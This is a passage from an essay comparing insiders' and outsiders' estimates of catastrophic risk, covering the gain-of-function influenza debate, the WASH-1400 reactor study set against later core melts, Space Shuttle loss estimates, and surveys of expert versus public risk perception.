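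The journals' editors asked a US government advisory board on biosecurity to review the papers. The board at first wanted the methods left out, but later approved full publication of revised versions. Meanwhile, in January 2012, the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days, while defending it as safe and important. They extended the pause and ended it themselves a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

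The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs in federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked for an assessment of the risks.

### The critics' estimate

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked at a health security centre, supported the pause and offered a rough calculation in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Both belonged to the wider field of infectious disease research, but they were outside assessors of this work because neither made such viruses.

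They began with US records of accidents involving dangerous germs from 2004 to 2010. Four workers had caught infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The records covered 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), so the infection rate was at least 0.2% per laboratory-year. In published models, an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global outbreak of a transmissible flu. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

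Past flu pandemics have infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that 1% to 60% of infected people would die. Their article originally put the toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, which an erratum later corrected. In a population of 7 billion, these rates give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. That would average 1,700 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year of work.

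Lipsitch and Inglesby called these calculations illustrative and listed reasons why the estimate might be too high. Laboratories doing this work usually took extra precautions, and a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. But the estimate could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels.

### How Fouchier reached 33 billion years

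Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same US records but counted in person-years (one person with access to a laboratory for one year). Because none of the recorded infections involved a virus, he estimated fewer than one infection in 70,000 person-years, or 1.4 per 100,000. He then reduced this figure for each precaution taken in Rotterdam.

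| Step | Multiply by | Result per person-year (upper limit) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in the records | – | 1.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | Count of reported infections |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training, working in pairs | 0.1 | 1.4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 0.35 | 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | Studies of flu vaccines in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 0.2 | 1 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | Studies of human and bird flu |
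| Chance that an infected worker spreads the virus | 0.05 to 0.6 | 5 × 10<sup>-9</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | The range his critics used |
| Vaccinated and treated workers release less virus | 0.01 | 5 × 10<sup>-11</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | Assumption, with some support from studies |
| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 people to one or none | 0.01 | 5 × 10<sup>-13</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>-12</sup> | Laboratory policy and a study of ordinary contacts |
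| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10<sup>-13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>-12</sup> | Judgement based on ferret experiments |

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so the higher figure becomes 3 × 10<sup>-11</sup> per year, or less than one event in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this risk "negligible".

The two sides estimated slightly different events. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a pandemic, while Fouchier estimated the chance that an infected worker passes the virus to anyone else, which would happen more often. However, he reached his figure by adjusting their 5% to 60% chance of global spread, so the two estimates can still reasonably be compared.

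The 40-million-fold gap is the product of three differences. Fouchier's starting rate of infection, converted to a ten-person laboratory, was about one-fourteenth of his critics'. His adjustment for vaccines and drugs, based on published figures, lowered his estimate by another factor of 14. His other four adjustments, for equipment and training, virus release, quarantine and transmissibility, together lowered it by a factor of 200,000. Without those four, the two estimates would have differed by a factor of about 200.

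### When one failure disables several safeguards

Multiplying the factors like this is correct only if each safeguard still works when the others have failed. But several of Fouchier's safeguards depend on somebody noticing the accident. A worker who does not know about an exposure will not take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine.

Rozell's *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* cites a study that put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5% to 15%. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, vaccination alone does little to reduce how much virus an infected person releases, and Fouchier's other figures stay the same, his upper estimate rises about 5,000-fold, to one event in 7 million years. That is still a small risk for one laboratory, so unnoticed exposures alone would not bring his estimate close to his critics'.

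Accidents outside the laboratory would bypass even more of the safeguards. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three incidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had disclosed in 2014. In each, staff had sent infectious material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know it contained a dangerous flu virus. The people who received it had no reason to take special precautions. Even a one-in-a-million annual chance of infection by this route would add a risk up to 10,000 times larger than Fouchier's total. To defend his estimate of one event in 33 billion years, he would have had to show that such mistakes cause infections far less often than once in a million years.

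Lipsitch and Inglesby cited Ord and colleagues here, whose formula for argument failure makes the same general point about very small estimates. They also had more specific objections:

- Fouchier counted some precautions twice. Many workers in the US records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the recorded infections were partly ones that had occurred despite these protections.
- He excluded infections with bacteria but kept the time spent in bacterial laboratories. He also set his upper limit at one infection over the whole period, a third of what a record with none can rule out.
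- Treating a vaccinated worker with antiviral drugs probably reduces infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100, and only if somebody detects the infection in time.
- The American records contained no viral infections, but such infections had occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Laboratories also under-report infections.

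Fouchier had called several of his figures conservative, but Lipsitch and Inglesby called his assumptions "anticonservative", and on the evidence they presented they were right. Fouchier had acknowledged that his count of person-years made the infection rate look too low.

### The case for counting precautions

Fouchier's main complaint, that an average across many laboratories is a poor guide to the risk at one that takes unusual care, was also reasonable. Staff in ordinary level 3 laboratories work at cabinets with open fronts, whereas his staff handled the virus through gloves fixed to airtight boxes. They worked in pairs when handling animals, and American and Dutch officials inspected the building. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a risk assessment should take account of such measures, but wanted impartial assessors to decide how much they reduced the risk.

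He also noted that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. This is weak evidence because, by his own account, just over a handful of laboratories had done such work with bird flu. Ten years without an infection at six laboratories would rule out only infection rates above about 5% per laboratory per year, and both sides' estimates are far below that.

In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015), Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington accepted, for the sake of argument, Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory per year. Across 30 laboratories over ten years, that rate gives a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. Klotz then assumed a 10% chance that the infection would cause a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did. The average toll would be 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory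 per year.

But Klotz had accepted only half of the calculation. In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), Fouchier objected that Klotz used 10% for the chance of spread, when Fouchier himself had argued for about one in 100,000. He also thought 30 laboratories was far too many. But he accepted three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's points: his tenfold allowance for equipment and training was an assumption that needed more analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and no biosafety measure could stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He did not recalculate the total.

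At a symposium in December 2014, after Lipsitch presented his estimates, Fouchier said he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". He published his own estimates the following month. Rozell, who reviewed the competing estimates from outside virology, doubted that another calculation would settle the dispute. The two sides used different units, treated uncertainty differently and disagreed about what counted as evidence. For instance, Fouchier saw no reason to count the CDC incidents because they had caused no infections, while his critics saw them as evidence that safety procedures fail.

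### Two descriptions of one virus

When Fouchier first discussed the modified H5N1 in public, he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By 2012 he was stressing that it spread less readily between ferrets than seasonal flu. Michael Imperiale, a member of the advisory board that had reviewed the work, complained that Fouchier's new account was "not what was in the paper". In his 2015 letter, Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets was unlikely to spread as efficiently among people, and that a death toll in the millions was unrealistic.

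Boundary-work theory would predict this change, since Fouchier gave the more alarming description when announcing a discovery and the milder one when his field faced restrictions. Lipsitch and Inglesby suspected that the aim was to make the experiments seem less risky, and knew of no new data that explained the change. A more innocent possibility is that the first remark was an exaggeration, which Fouchier corrected when people took it literally. He also had some evidence for the milder description, because none of the six ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died. But with so few animals, that result is compatible with a death rate as high as 46%.

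The milder description also weakened the case for doing the experiments. Supporters said the experiments would help health officials recognise dangerous viruses in nature, but that only works if results in ferrets apply to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a hypothetical case in which a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to humans. The risk would then be a quarter of their original estimate, and they still considered that exceptionally high, but officials who relied on the results would be wrong three times out of four. Fouchier had already argued that ferrets could still teach scientists how flu spreads, as mice teach them about immunology. That is a good defence of the experiments as basic science, but the public, who bear the risk, could expect less benefit from them.

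Fouchier disclosed that he did this kind of research with European and American public money and held a related patent, so readers could see that he had a stake in the answer. He also showed every step of his calculation, which let his critics identify which assumptions mattered.

### The commissioned estimate

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, $1.1 million for the risk assessment the government wanted, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon did not do such experiments itself, but NIH funded them. Inglesby and Fouchier both sat on the panel that discussed Gryphon's results before the government's advisory board.

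*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) explains that Gryphon mainly compared modified viruses with natural ones to find out how much the modifications added to the risk. Gryphon also produced some absolute figures, including an estimate that accidents in this type of research in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year, as reported in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). An outbreak of a natural flu strain from a laboratory might kill 4 million to 80 million people.

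Gryphon's probability covers the whole country, while the other estimates are per laboratory, so they must be scaled up for comparison. Klotz counted 15 laboratories affected by the funding pause. Multiplied by 15, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range becomes 0.15% to 1.5% per year, which is 15 to 75 times higher than Gryphon's. Fouchier's upper figure becomes about one in 2 billion, which is 40,000 to 2 million times lower than Gryphon's. This comparison is rough, because the laboratories differed and some worked on coronaviruses. Still, the commissioned estimate suggests that the critics overstated the risk somewhat and that Fouchier understated it enormously.

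### From a pause to a ban

*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a new system for reviewing proposals. The argument continued, and COVID-19 intensified it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered new restrictions, and agencies suspended 40 projects that year. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

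In July 2026 the White House approved a policy that ends federal funding for seven categories of experiment, including those that could make a germ spread more easily. It also bars funding for mirror life. The United States Government (2026) wrote that in "clear cases" the potential benefits of research do not outweigh its risks. An independent board, rather than the funding agencies themselves, will now review proposals that might fall under the ban. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation was planned for mid-November 2026.

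The American Society for Microbiology, whose members' grants are at stake, objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Lipsitch's criticism is harder to explain by self-interest, because he has long argued for stricter controls. He thought the policy was so unclear that it might be too lax or too strict in practice. The benefits of the research are also disputed. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by congressional auditors, found no broad agreement on how far such research had directly led to vaccines. The auditors also urged the health department to publish more about how it assesses the risks.

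### The origin of COVID-19

Virologists have also had to judge their own field on whether a laboratory accident started the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. They declared no competing interests. One of them, Peter Daszak, had helped to organise the statement and ran EcoHealth Alliance, which had passed American public money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory that some people suspected was the source of the virus. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from him in June 2021. Readers needed to know about his connection to the institute to decide how much weight to give his assurance, though the connection does not show that the statement was wrong about the virus.

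In 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts from 47 countries. On average, they gave a 77% chance that the Covid-19 pandemic began naturally, through an animal, and a 21% chance that it began with a research accident. About one in five put the chance of a natural origin at 50% or less. Most of the experts therefore favoured a natural origin without treating a research accident as a conspiracy theory. These figures are opinions, and some respondents worked in fields whose reputation and funding would suffer if a laboratory proved to be the source.

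The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. Proof of a research accident would show that laboratories start pandemics more often than once in a billion years, but it would be weak evidence about the precautions in Rotterdam. A proven natural origin would be compatible with both Fouchier's estimate and his critics', because even at the critics' highest figure most laboratories would work for centuries without starting a pandemic.

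## How did engineers' accident estimates compare with the accidents that followed?

No event has yet tested the competing figures for the flu laboratories. Nuclear and space engineers also published estimates of the risk of disaster, and reactors and the Space Shuttle then operated long enough to have accidents. Both had accidents more often than the official figures implied, but the gap was far smaller for reactors than for the Shuttle.

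### How the reactor estimate worked

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory told Congress that a large reactor accident could at worst kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

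Fifteen years later the commission tried to calculate it. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years, mostly at the commission's headquarters. Some officials hoped the results would prove reactors safe, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The NRC had taken over regulation by the time the team finished, and it published the final report, *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400.

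Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it will melt if all cooling fails. No American commercial reactor of the kind in the study had suffered a meltdown, so the team had to build its estimate from smaller failures. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next, depending on whether the emergency cooling works and the containment building holds. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as emergency cooling that does not come on, and works back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. The analyst adds the probabilities of rare faults if any one of them would cause the failure, and multiplies them if all must occur together.

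Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts can understate the chance that they fail together. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a power cut, the figure is about one in 1,000. Engineers call these shared failures common-cause failures. Fouchier's estimate for his flu laboratory had the same weakness.

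In WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. They gave their probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, which would put the rate between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000. They expected most melts to kill nobody, and calculated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. They conceded that they could not prove their list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. Unlike the first Brookhaven report on colliders, WASH-1400 left it to "a broader segment of society" to decide what risk was acceptable.

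### The Lewis review

After two years of criticism, the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. It included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people with no previous involvement. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

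Lewis and colleagues found errors in both directions. The study's cautious assumptions, borrowed from regulators, made the risk look higher. So did its failure to account for operators improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Its poor treatment of common-cause failures probably made the risk look lower, as would any accidents missing from its trees. Lewis and colleagues also doubted that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed.

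Lewis and colleagues were harsher about how the NRC had presented and defended the work. The executive summary, the only part most people read, did not make the uncertainties clear enough. Some NRC staff had developed what at worst looked like a "siege mentality", and had stubbornly defended one calculation that the reviewers considered indefensible. But the reviewers had some sympathy for the staff, because they faced irrational attacks as well as rational ones.

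Other analysts thought that WASH-1400 was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compared the Lewis review with earlier work by the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the American utilities. It concluded that WASH-1400 had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. It also found the error bars 13 times too narrow, so the industry agreed with the critics that WASH-1400 had understated its uncertainty.

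In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement withdrawing the commission's endorsement of the report's executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC had called the report "soundly based and impressive" in 1975, but it no longer regarded the report's figure for the overall risk as reliable. From then on, its staff had to enclose the Lewis review with every copy they sent out. The NRC still wanted to use the report's method more widely, especially for comparing one danger with another.

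Ten weeks later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had used the trees to identify both weaknesses, small leaks and human error, as important contributors to the risk, even though nobody could trust its estimate of the total. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect these findings.

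### Counting the core melts

By January 2026 the world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, about one would be expected in that time. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, lists several, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 and a partial melt at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989.

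The last column of the table shows how likely at least that many melts would be if the 1975 figure were right and the melts were independent.

| What counts | Melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Melts expected | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors only | 1 | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Worldwide, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 20,551 | 1 in 6,900 | 1.03 | 8.5% |
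| Worldwide, with each Fukushima core separate | 5 | 20,551 | 1 in 4,100 | 1.03 | 0.4% |
| The same, plus Greifswald | 6 | 20,551 | 1 in 3,400 | 1.03 | 0.07% |

The American row is the fairest test of WASH-1400 because the study covered only the water-cooled reactors then in use in the United States. Three Mile Island alone does not refute the study's figure, but it is harder to reconcile with the industry-side view that the risk was 12 times lower than the study estimated. If that difference applied to core melts, the chance of at least one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years would be about 2%.

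The result also depends on when the count ends. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* raises this objection to all such comparisons. If the count had ended in the spring of 1979, when large American reactors had run for fewer than 400 reactor-years, the same single accident would have made the estimate look much worse.

The worldwide rows combine different reactor designs. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet type that Rasmussen's team never studied, and it lacked a Western-style containment building. The three Fukushima meltdowns had a single cause, a tsunami that knocked out the plant's power. If they count as one accident, the data are compatible with a true rate between about one in 2,300 and one in 33,000, which includes the 1975 figure. Counting them as three gives a range of about one in 1,800 to one in 13,000, which excludes that figure.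 Rose and Sweeting, in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, also ask whether accidents at one site are independent.

Counting Fukushima as one accident makes the statistics sounder, but the engineers' method was still flawed. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) points out that standard analyses treated each reactor as if it stood alone in ideal surroundings. These analyses therefore left out the possibility that one flood could disable several reactors at once.

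Even the list of accidents is uncertain. Ha-Duong and Journé (2014) found no authoritative public record, so they compiled their own for *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*. The World Nuclear Association mentions about ten further core melts, mostly in military or experimental reactors. The table omits both these melts and the years those reactors ran. The British Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) gives a rate of one meltdown in about 4,600 reactor-years, but it counts the 1957 fire at Windscale, a military reactor, and leaves out Fukushima.

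Judged by the worldwide record, the 1975 figure was probably too low by a factor of three to five. The observed rate falls within the study's own range whether one counts three melts or five, though only just with five. That is a respectable result for a first attempt to estimate the rate of an event that no such reactor had yet suffered. The Lewis review was right that readers should not rely on the central figure.

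### Smaller numbers since

Engineers now calculate much lower frequencies, about one core melt in a million reactor-years for the best operating plants. The World Nuclear Association expects designs of the next decade to reach almost one in 10 million. Raju (2014) argues in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* that the accident record rules out the most optimistic of these estimates, even after allowing for differences in safety over time and between regions.

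The new designs have no operating record of their own, so experience can't yet contradict or support their estimated accident rates. To confirm a rate below one in a million per reactor-year with 95% confidence, the world's 415 operating reactors would have to run for more than 7,000 years without a meltdown.

Sornette and colleagues found, using a database compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, that the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl. Rose and Sweeting, who used data from Sovacool and from the *Guardian* newspaper, found few or no signs that operators had learned from past accidents. However, Sornette and colleagues also found that the share of incidents that became very costly had not changed, and that a damage curve from the 1970s understated the frequency of accidents costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Wheatley, Sovacool and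 Sornette (2015) calculated in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage from 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. Because losses are so concentrated, a long record of minor incidents is of little use in predicting the next disaster.

### How the calculations survived Fukushima

The profession remains confident. American Nuclear Society's *Safety of Nuclear Power* describes its approach to safety as "a model in any industrial setting". John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, asked in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) how faith in reactor calculations had survived the disaster, and identified four defences:

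- The calculations had not failed, because the tsunami was larger than anything the plant had to withstand.
- They had failed at Fukushima, but other countries had different reactors and better regulators.
- They were sound, but people had broken the rules on which they depended.
- They had been flawed, but engineers had since corrected them.

The World Nuclear Association gives versions of several of these in its account. It stresses that the Fukushima reactors were old and of a different design from Three Mile Island's, and says newer reactors, which can cool themselves without electricity, would have avoided the accident. It adds that attention has since turned to organisational weaknesses.

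Even if these points are all true, they do not justify the original figures, since a calculation of how often reactors melt should already allow for ageing plants and careless organisations. The argument from design is also weaker than it sounds, because two of the three reactors that melted belonged to the same General Electric family as Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the plant Rasmussen's team used as its model of a boiling-water reactor.

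Downer's scheme also has a weakness, because almost any defence of a calculation, including a correct one, fits under one of his headings. A defence is more credible if engineers had excluded the plant from their assurances before it failed. Rasmussen's team had excluded designs like Chernobyl's by limiting the study to American water-cooled reactors, whereas the excuses for Fukushima came only after the accident.

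### The Space Shuttle

The shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the investigating commission, asked people at NASA how often they expected to lose a shuttle. *Big Bang, Low Bar* repeats the figures from his appendix to the commission's report. Managers aimed for one loss in 100,000 flights, while engineers thought that about one in 100 was realistic. Feynman remarked that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

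NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in every 68 flights. It lost *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th, in 2003. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' was.

Feynman asked the engineers for their estimates after *Challenger*, when they already knew of one loss in 25 flights, which gave them an unfair advantage. Better evidence of foresight comes from Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the accident, he warned his managers in a memo that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail and kill the crew. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay,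 but they overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected.

Boisjoly and his managers worked for the same company and had the same data, so their disagreement is hard to explain by ignorance. The managers had to answer to an impatient customer. They also fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which people who run a programme have fewer doubts than those who produce the knowledge behind it.

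People who worked closely with the hardware were not always more cautious. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that a main engine would fail. NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre in Alabama said one in 300, and an independent consultant thought one or two in 100 was reasonable. An engineer at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said one in 10,000. That engineer knew the engine well but also worked for the company that sold it. There are too few estimates here to separate the influence of rank from that of employer.

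The managers' figure also began as a goal. An organisation can easily come to treat a target as an estimate when it has designed everything to meet that target and nobody has measured the result. The reactor industry runs the same risk, because regulators require designers to show that the calculated core-melt frequency is below a set limit.

In 2011, as the programme was ending, NASA analysts used what they had learned over 30 years to re-estimate the risk of past flights at roughly one in 10 for the earliest and one in 90 for the last. If they were right, even the engineers' estimate of one in 100 was far too low for the early years. But one in 10 may be too high, because with that risk on every flight, the chance of completing the 24 missions before *Challenger* without a loss would have been only about 8%.

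### When engineers overestimated the danger

Engineers sometimes overestimate risk. In the 1960s NASA had General Electric calculate the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home safely. The answer was below 5%, as Trudy Bell and Karl Esch recounted in *IEEE Spectrum* in 1989. NASA then attempted seven landings. Six succeeded, and all seven crews came home. At a 5% success rate, the chance of at least six successes in seven attempts is about one in 10 million. Improvements that NASA made after the calculation may explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

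According to Bell and Esch, NASA's administrator feared that the estimate would do great harm if it became public, and he stopped the agency from making such calculations. The shuttle programme therefore began without them. The estimate was exaggerated, and it discredited a method that might have corrected the managers' later optimism.

Nuclear engineers underestimated how often reactor cores would melt, but for a time they also overestimated how much harm a typical meltdown would do. Until the 1970s, according to the World Nuclear Association, they assumed that a melted core would be a major public hazard. At Three Mile Island, the molten fuel stayed inside the steel vessel and little radioactivity escaped. Fukushima released much more. Nobody there died of acute radiation sickness, though Japan's government later accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. The 3,400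 deaths in the 1957 study were a deliberate worst case, not a forecast of an ordinary meltdown.

Overestimates like these are probably more common than the literature suggests, because commissions investigate machines only after they fail.

### Fields with no accidents to count

Rasmussen's team had records of how often pumps and valves break, though they had never seen a commercial meltdown. The Lewis group accepted that experienced people can sometimes supply a missing probability by judgement, and gave the example of racetrack odds, which closely match results over the long run. But people who bet on horses regularly see the results and can correct their judgement. People who estimate the risk of a strangelet disaster, an outbreak of mirror bacteria or a takeover by AI can't do this, because nobody has seen one.

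The reactor estimate took three years and used component data, but it was probably wrong by a factor of three to five. Researchers in fields without such data should expect larger errors. The engineering cases do not show whether their estimates will be too optimistic or too pessimistic, since engineers were too optimistic about the shuttle and far too pessimistic about the Moon landings.

The case for listening to those closest to the work applies only partly to AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that Boisjoly had helped to design the part whose failure he predicted. AI researchers know today's systems in a similar way, but many of their gravest warnings concern systems that nobody has built. The gap between engineers' and managers' estimates is easier to look for in a new field, because researchers can compare the figures given by a laboratory's engineers and its director without waiting for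 an accident.

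## Do specialists rate the dangers of their own field lower than others do?

Specialists usually see less danger in a technology than the public does, though for some risks they see as much or more. The difference may arise because specialists know more than other people, or because they have an interest in a particular answer. People who think a technology is safe may also be more likely to make a career of it.

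### Toxicologists and their employers

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) gave the same questionnaire to 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. They report in *Intuitive Toxicology* that the public paid much less attention to dose than the toxicologists did. Many residents treated even a small exposure to a cancer-causing chemical as almost certain harm, and 30% did not agree that a one-in-10-million lifetime chance of cancer was too small to worry about. Knowledge probably explains much of this gap, since the dose largely determines whether a chemical does harm.

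That explanation works less well for the differences among the toxicologists themselves. Those who worked for industry considered chemicals more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests in general predict effects on people. But when a test had found evidence that a chemical causes cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to humans. This suggests that a test's result influenced how far they trusted the method. The reason may not be bias, since industrial toxicologists may have seen more alarming results that later proved irrelevant to people. The public, by contrast, trusted animal tests far more when they found evidence of cancer.

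Later surveys found similar differences in two other countries. In Canada, *Intuitive Toxicology II* linked toxicologists' technical judgements to their employer, gender and worldview. In Britain, *Evaluating Chemical Risks* again found that toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities. The British toxicologists disagreed considerably about how toxic the chemicals in a set of animal studies were, and had mixed views on whether such studies could predict effects on people. They were still fairly confident that science could assess human risks accurately.

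### Who worries about nuclear waste

In 1990 and 1991, Hank Jenkins-Smith's team at the University of New Mexico asked five groups in Colorado and New Mexico to rate the risk from each stage of handling nuclear waste, on a scale from "extreme risk" to "no risk". The scientists among them were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science who worked in physics, chemistry, geology, engineering, biology or medicine, so most were probably not specialists in nuclear waste. The table, based on *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, gives the share of each group who saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk.

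| Group | People | Transporting waste | Storing it permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group | 947 | 71% | 69% |
| General public | 1,098 | 65% | 56% |
| Members of business associations | 821 | 37% | 35% |
| Scientists and engineers | 1,011 | 28% | 25% |
| State legislators | 98 | 27% | 27% |

The scientists were far less worried than the public, but so were the legislators and business people, who had no special training in the subject, so a low estimate of the risk does not require scientific knowledge. The scientists still thought it important for the government to reduce the risk from radioactive waste, rating how critical this was at 7.7 out of 10 on average, against 8.5 for the public. Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, paid for the survey. The department produces nuclear waste, but the published results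 include plenty that it would not have welcomed.

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, analysed the answers of 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same ones. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. This isn't clear evidence that people play down the dangers of their own field, even though physicists and engineers are closer to the nuclear industry. Each group may have given most weight to the part of the problem it understood best, since life scientists know more about what radiation does to the body, and physicists and engineers know more about how to contain it.

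Scientists' views of risk also varied by employer, whatever their discipline. Those at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than business consultants and those in federal organisations or private research laboratories. As with the toxicologists, employers may influence their staff's opinions, or people may choose employers whose work they approve of.

### Biotechnology and nanotechnology

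Savadori, Savio and Nicotra (2004), in *Expert and Public Perception of Risk from Biotechnology*, compared how experts and members of the public judged applications in food and medicine. The public rated every application as riskier than the experts did, and the experts saw more benefits. Both groups worried more about food than about medicine. For medical applications, the benefits experts saw helped to predict how risky they judged an application to be. A treatment's usefulness has no bearing on how likely it is to do harm, so the experts' risk ratings may partly have reflected whether they approved of the treatment.

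Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, put identically worded questions about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of a few atoms or molecules, to 1,015 American adults and 363 leading researchers in the field. The public was more concerned about five of the seven risks: loss of privacy, loss of jobs, terrorism, an arms race and self-replicating robots. The researchers were more concerned about pollution and new health problems.

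These two exceptions are hard to explain as simply a wish to protect the field, because pollution and illness are the dangers most likely to bring regulation. They are also the dangers researchers are best trained to judge. Scientists and policymakers had complained for some time about the lack of research into the health effects of nanomaterials, while the news media had paid the subject little attention. But expressing concern was not entirely against the researchers' interests, since unknown health effects are also a reason to fund more studies.

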